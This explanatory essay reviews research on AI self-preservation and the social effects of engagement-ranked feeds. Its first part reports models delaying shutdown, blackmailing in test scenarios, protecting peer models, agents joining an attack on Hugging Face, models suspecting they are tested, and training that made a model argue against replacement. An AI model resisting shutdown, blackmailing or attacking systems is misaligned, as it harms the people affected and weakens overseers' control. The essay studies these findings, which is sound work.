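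In a discussion of instrumental goals under Google DeepMind's post about its results, one commenter argued that the model probably worked out that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, but gave more weight to a clear instruction to allow shutdown. On this view, developers can't rely on such instructions, because they would need one for every harmful action that might help with a task. The commenter also expected reasoning about instrumental goals to become stronger as companies train models on longer tasks.

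One of the researchers replied that a model might prevent a shutdown either because shutdown would interrupt a particular task or because training had given the model a general tendency to preserve itself whenever it can. The researcher thought the first possibility, together with following instructions, was enough to explain the results. The commenter answered that a general tendency would require only the same reasoning applied to more tasks.

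They disagree more about what will happen next than about the experiment. If Gemini delayed its shutdown because being off would stop it from finishing the maths, that counts as self-preservation in the strict sense, even if it lasted only a few minutes. It doesn't show that Gemini valued its survival before the task began or after it ended. Longer training might make the self-preservation last, but tests that end after a few maths problems can't show whether it would.

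Some findings fit poorly with self-interest. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (Yang) groups studies in which models protected other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents working on narrow hacking exercises took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, an outside evaluator, classified 97 of 100 sampled participants as interested in how the exercises' scoring worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). METR did not list survival as a motive, and some agents ended their own runs to get information for others.

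### Role-play and stories about AI

Language models are trained on many stories in which a computer resists being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think this largely explains the blackmail, because Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and involved little tool use. In their view, the model treated the fictional emails as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it with the behaviour it predicted for an AI character.

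Two experiments tested whether a model's behaviour depends on the character it plays. In the first, a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the instructions gave the AI a name other than Claude. A name doesn't affect how useful survival is, but it could affect which character the model plays. In the second, training a model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, together with documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

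This is fairly good evidence that a model's expectations about AI characters affect what it does. It is weaker evidence that science fiction caused the original behaviour, since a treatment can work without reversing the cause. Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether Anthropic's later training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, and concluded that it had not. A habit learned in training is therefore a less likely explanation for the blackmail than for the unfinished programming tasks.

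In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) examined the blackmail scenario in four other models, whose written reasoning they could edit. From each model, they took 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail. For each sentence in a chain, they had the model rewrite the reasoning from that point 100 times, and looked at what happened in the rewrites where the sentence's idea never came back.

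Sentences about survival, such as one declaring that the model's survival outweighed ethical considerations, had almost no effect on outcomes. The change was about 0.001 to 0.003 on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. With only two possible outcomes, a value of 0.002 would be like a change from 50% to about 53%. Sentences in which the model formed a plan had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the talk of survival was mostly an after-the-fact justification.

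This result is a strong reason not to treat a model's dramatic statements as its motive. It doesn't rule out a motive that the model never put into words, or one already present in the plan. A wish to cancel the shutdown could shape the plan even without the sentence stating it.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to measure the bias without relying on what a model says about itself. Researchers give a model the scores of an old system and a better replacement, then ask whether to switch. The model answers once as the old system and once as the replacement, and in a further version as a neutral judge. If its answer depends on its role, something other than the scores has affected it. But the instructions assign the role, so a model that is only playing its part could show the same bias as one that tends to preserve itself.

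Training can produce self-preserving behaviour. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained a model on single answers that treated its continued operation as worth protecting. The model then argued against shutdown or replacement in longer conversations it had not trained on. For example, as a university help-desk assistant facing an account migration, it argued clearly for its own preservation but did not refuse or deceive anyone. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models trained more on human ratings expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. It also warns that choosing to keep running in a test doesn't show that a model has a motive to survive.

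A good deal of evidence therefore supports critics such as Boudry, who regards the whole pattern as role-play. The behaviour changes with the wording, the name of the character and the kind of task, which we would not expect of a strong and stable drive. The models may also detect that they are being tested. Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply under its original instructions, and in 89% of its failures after the advance warning.

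But role-play is only reassuring if it stays within fiction. The Next Web points out that blackmail harms the victim just as much whether or not the AI was acting out a role. An agent that treats an actual shutdown as a scene in a story could still use its tools to do real damage. The role-play explanation does suggest a remedy, though, since developers can change which character a model tends to play.

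*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of dangerous properties in AI systems and rates the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards it but has serious weaknesses. None of the studies did well on whether its results would carry over to real use. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the newest models, but doubts about artificial test settings still apply to much of the later work.

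### What follows for a recommender

Nobody could run these tests on an ordinary ranker, because it takes no instructions and so cannot obey or refuse a shutdown request. It also finishes each task in less than a second, so a shutdown would interrupt almost nothing. The agents' behaviour is therefore no evidence that a more accurate ranker would start to resist shutdown. The agents' high rates of compliance do not show that rankers are safe either, because a ranker does not stop by following an instruction.

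The results matter more for a shopping assistant that waits weeks for a price to fall, because its task would be unfinished the whole time, and unfinished work seems to be one of the main reasons agents carry on. We can't apply rates from the programming tests to shopping, because Qwen's rate went from 0.9% to 11.7% even between two kinds of programming work. But if an assistant ignored even 1% of requests to stop, 10,000 out of a million cancelled tasks would continue, and some would end in purchases the customer no longer wanted.

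A company could adapt the method of Biyani and colleagues by inserting genuine and forged stop requests into recorded shopping sessions. The forged ones would be needed because a shop could easily sabotage an assistant that obeyed any message telling it to stop. The shop could hide such a message on its product page to keep the assistant from looking at competing shops.

Companies should also be careful about how they train an assistant to talk about itself. In the help-desk example, self-preservation came from training on answers that mentioned the assistant's accumulated context and familiarity with the user. These are also natural selling points for a personal shopping assistant. An assistant trained to remind customers of what they would lose by switching to a rival might make the same argument when its developers want to replace it.

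## Harm from a narrow optimiser that has no goal of surviving

A recommender can do a lot of harm without resisting shutdown or changes. A company can't directly observe whether a post was worth someone's time, so it trains the recommender and ranks posts using a **proxy objective**, a measurable stand-in such as clicks or watch time. A proxy can be accurate for most posts and still fail badly when a recommender uses it to choose among thousands of posts for a billion people.

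### How a good proxy picks a bad post

Suppose a platform has five posts to rank and asks users afterwards whether they want more posts like each one, counting "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. The figures are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like, reply or share | Average rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weather notice | 2% | 0.0 |
| Local news report | 5% | 0.3 |
| Recipe | 8% | 0.4 |
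| Friend's wedding photo | 12% | 0.7 |
| Insult aimed at a political party | 15% | −0.2 |

Among the first four posts, engagement is an excellent guide to what people value, because ranking by engagement gives the same order as ranking by value. But a feed that ranks by engagement puts the insult first, even though it is the only post with a negative rating.

Ranking makes such exceptions matter more because users mostly see the posts at the top. Suppose the proxy is a good guide to 99% of posts, but the other 1% resemble the insult and draw more engagement than anything else. Someone who read posts at random would rarely come across one of these. But 1,000 candidates would include about ten of them, and the ranker would put them in the first ten places, where they would fill the user's first screen.

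The problem in this example is that the formula counts only the chance of engagement. The predictions are all correct, so a more accurate model would not help. The harm also doesn't require the feed to change anyone's tastes, as user tampering does. If the platform added *w* times the rating to the chance of engagement, the wedding photo would rank above the insult when 0.12 + 0.7*w* > 0.15 − 0.2*w*, or when *w* is above about 0.03. This is a tiny change, but it requires ratings, which platforms rarely have.

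### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected such ratings from 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They took the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about all of them in random order.

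The results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers usually vary. The tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose expressed more anger than the recent tweets (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). Users felt worse about those opponents after reading the algorithm's tweets (0.17 SD). They also valued the algorithm's political tweets less than the recent political ones (0.18 SD).

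However, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 SD, so the proxy had some value. It did worst on political tweets. In Twitter's internal tests, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, and a company that considered only those tests would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Milli and colleagues also worked out what each user would have seen if the feed had ranked the same tweets by the user's own ratings. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Stated preferences are therefore also an imperfect proxy. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostile content fell sharply without this narrowing of views.

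The audit had only about twenty tweets per user to rearrange, and it measured reactions to single tweets. It could not establish whether any change in users' opinions lasted beyond the survey.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a longer effect on X. The 1,256 American participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model picked out posts that expressed several kinds of hostility, such as support for political violence or contempt for the other party's supporters. The feeds stayed unchanged for three days. For the next week, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others.

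Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw about 91% fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw 23% more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Both changes are small on a 100-point scale, and the margin of error for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. People also felt less angry and sad while reading the calmer feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

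The calmer feed did not significantly reduce engagement. In the same experiment, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An engagement-based feed might therefore promote hostility partly by promoting politics in general, and not simply because hostility gets clicks.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a larger test, in which 9,386 users had either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, most of them designed to reduce polarisation. Of the ten main outcomes the researchers had named in advance, three changed significantly: polarisation, positive experiences on the platform, and active time. The other seven, including mental health and political knowledge, did not. So better ranking can help somewhat, but not with everything that people blame on feeds.

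### Switching the whole algorithm on or off

The experiments on hostile posts changed one part of the feed, but Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared X's full algorithm with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some had to switch feeds, while others stayed on the one they already used. The table gives the effect of switching, in standard deviations (SD).

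| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are. Of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed, 40.9% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

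The difference between the two columns probably arises because people who saw the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. This could also explain an earlier result from Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved users to a chronological feed and found no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Those users had already spent years with the algorithm, so the experiment tested whether removing it reversed any effects it had already had.

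Gauthier and colleagues can't fully rule out another explanation, that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may react differently from people who had kept the default. The political effects also seem to come almost entirely from Republicans and independents, and they concern one platform under one owner. After seven weeks of X, the estimated effect on how much people hated their opponents was almost exactly zero, although some sign of an increase should have appeared if feeds caused one.

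### What ranking causes and what people look for

People who watch extreme videos may have been looking for them. Tracking studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached such videos through subscriptions or links on other sites. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes Manoel Ribeiro, who co-wrote one study of the site, as saying that people who followed its recommendations at random would probably watch less radical content than they usually do.

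Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, separated the two causes by experiment. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four studies with a total of 8,883 people. In three of the studies, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from four recommendations. Some participants were shown three recommendations that took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others were shown two from each side.

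The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, the share of liberal videos in what people watched was 6 percentage points higher for liberals and 12 points lower for conservatives. Random clicking would have produced a change of about 12 points, so much of the effect came from which videos were offered. Viewers' own preferences also had an effect, since people in every group chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict.

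Their opinions hardly changed. Most of the effects on attitudes were too small to distinguish from zero, although the studies could reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05, both towards conservative views and both in the same study. The fourth study tested the "rabbit hole" theory by showing some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos. These people ended up with much the same opinions as people whose sequence stayed at one level.

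This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations do not quickly radicalise ordinary viewers. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of years of use, as the researchers acknowledge, and a sample of this size could miss a small group of people who are unusually easy to influence.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), however, reports a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that rewarded engagement made the audience more polarised and increased its consumption of extreme content. This is compatible with the YouTube result, because people can sort themselves into more separate audiences without changing their opinions on gun control.

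Taken together, the experiments show that ranking clearly changes what people see and do, and sometimes changes what they think. The changes in opinion are usually small and depend on the platform and on what the alternative feed contains.

### Why a company keeps a feed that resists nothing

These systems appeal to companies largely because they increase engagement. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, the algorithm increased use among people who were new to it. Separately, Meta's chronological feed reduced use. Suppose a feed earns $10 billion a year from advertising and a chronological version would reduce people's time on it by 3%. If revenue fell in proportion, the company would lose $300 million a year. Its accounts would show that loss but not any improvement in public debate.

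The same imbalance affects A/B tests. If they measure only watch time, a harmful feature that increases it can be selected and stay in use for years. A company can also easily draw the wrong conclusion from a single one-month test. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used a model to estimate how a chronological feed would affect sharing. The feed was estimated to reduce sharing by an average of 1.5 reposts per user, but to increase it in about a third of the months.

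Creators also depend on the ranking, though not all of them would want to keep it. On X, entertainment accounts supplied 51.6% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 42.4% in the chronological one. The share from news organisations was 11.3% in the algorithmic feed and 26.7% in the chronological one. Switching the algorithm off would therefore hurt many entertainers and help many publishers, and a company considering it would hear from both groups.

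The experiment suggests that many people use X's algorithmic feed because it is the default and would not strongly resist losing it. About three-quarters of the participants had been using that feed. When the researchers moved some of them to the chronological feed, their engagement fell by an amount too small to be statistically significant. However, the researchers were paying them to stay on the chronological feed, so some might have switched back otherwise.

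These experiments show why a company would want to keep its feed, but they aren't evidence of how any company made that decision. Companies do choose to change their feeds substantially. In 2021, for example, Facebook reduced the visibility of political and civic news. Getting a company to adjust a profitable recommender is much easier than getting it to operate without one.

### Do recommenders make a catastrophe more likely?

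Some people who work on catastrophic risk think that feeds belong among their concerns even if no feed ever tries to survive. They consider feeds a risk factor, the philosopher Toby Ord's term for something that makes a catastrophe more likely without causing it directly. In their view, feeds reward anger and distract people from important subjects, which leaves the public less informed and less willing to cooperate. Such a society would be worse at preventing a war, containing a pandemic or regulating dangerous technology.

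In one of their examples, a major report on climate change came out in August 2021, at about the same time as the footballer Lionel Messi's move to Paris Saint-Germain, and the football news drew attention away from it. Nobody had to spread a lie for this to happen. A feed that ranks by engagement would favour the Messi story, although newspapers would probably have given it plenty of space even without such feeds.

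In a far more serious example, Amnesty International concluded that Facebook's systems had sometimes promoted hateful messages about the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, as well as failing to stop them. Soldiers drove more than 700,000 Rohingya out of the country, and hatred of the Rohingya is older than Facebook, so it is hard to determine how much the feed contributed. But even a small contribution to an atrocity on this scale would be a terrible result for a system that was only predicting engagement.

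Sceptics reply that these social harms, though grave, differ in kind from an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or permanent collapse. Societies have recovered from propaganda and bad newspapers before. Some researchers also think people are less gullible, and fake news less influential, than popular accounts suggest.

A calculation with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose failed cooperation has a 2% chance of leading to a global catastrophe this century, public ignorance and mistrust raise that by a tenth, to 2.2%, and feeds are responsible for a fifth of the increase. Feeds would then add 0.04 percentage points, or 1 chance in 2,500, which would be worth preventing given the number of lives involved. But nobody has measured how much ignorance and mistrust raise the risk, or how much of that increase is due to feeds. If feeds contribute almost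 nothing to mistrust, they add almost no risk.

The field experiments compare individuals who live in the same society, so they can miss effects that reach everyone. Suppose feeds reward politicians for insulting each other, and politicians respond by doing it more. The insults would also reach people in the control group through television and conversation, and the experiment would find no difference between the groups. Milli and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both warn that their designs leave out changes in what people produce for the feed. The null results therefore don't refute the claim about society as a whole, but they do remove one of the simplest arguments for it, that each user becomes steadily more extreme.

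Some supporters also point out that democracy began to decline in many countries around 2012, when social media was spreading quickly. This is weak evidence, since a financial crisis and several wars happened in the same period.

The sceptics are right that most of the documented damage is social harm, which deserves attention whether or not it could end civilisation. The risk-factor argument is most convincing where it concerns a society's ability to notice and correct its mistakes. People can fix a bad feed only if enough of them agree that it is bad, and the feed itself can make that agreement harder to reach.

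### What makes a narrow optimiser more dangerous

The size of the audience matters first, because a tiny average effect can involve many people. If a feed with 500 million users changed the vote of one user in a thousand, it would change 500,000 votes. Reach also gives power to whoever controls the ranking. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared algorithmic and chronological feeds for the same Twitter users before the site became X. The algorithm concentrated attention on fewer accounts, and much of the extra attention went to the platform's owner, Elon Musk.

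A recommender can also change what people see faster than researchers can study the effects. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) reports that several of the site's ranking updates had an "immediate, massive, and sustained" effect on the political share of people's feeds, while the total volume of political posts changed by less than 1%. Gauthier and colleagues needed seven weeks to measure a change in opinion and published their results more than two years later, by which time X had changed its algorithm.

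Slow measurement would matter less if companies measured the right things themselves and let others check. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, points out that realistic experiments usually need the platform's cooperation, which is rare. Browser extensions work without that cooperation, but they have limits. Piccardi and colleagues had to tell participants to use X only through its website, and they could add hostile posts only from other participants' feeds because they had no access to X's full stock of posts.

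A feed mostly controls attention, so people can usually survive a day without it. A narrow optimiser that ran something people need every minute would be more dangerous, and could cause deaths even if it were no more intelligent than a video feed. Suppose a city used one to balance its electricity supply, with low cost as the target. The system might save money by keeping too little spare capacity, and it would seem to perform well until the first very cold night. The operators might then be unable to switch it off safely, especially if nobody on the staff still knew how to balance the supply by hand.

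A tested fallback greatly reduces this danger. OpenAI could begin to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it still had the previous one. X has a chronological feed, which thousands of study participants used for weeks without trouble. A short-video service whose users follow hardly anyone has no equally simple alternative, since a list of the newest videos from every stranger would be almost useless.

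Some of the damage can remain even with a good fallback. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, people who had used the algorithm for seven weeks would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched to it. They had followed those accounts themselves, so they still followed them after the algorithm was turned off.
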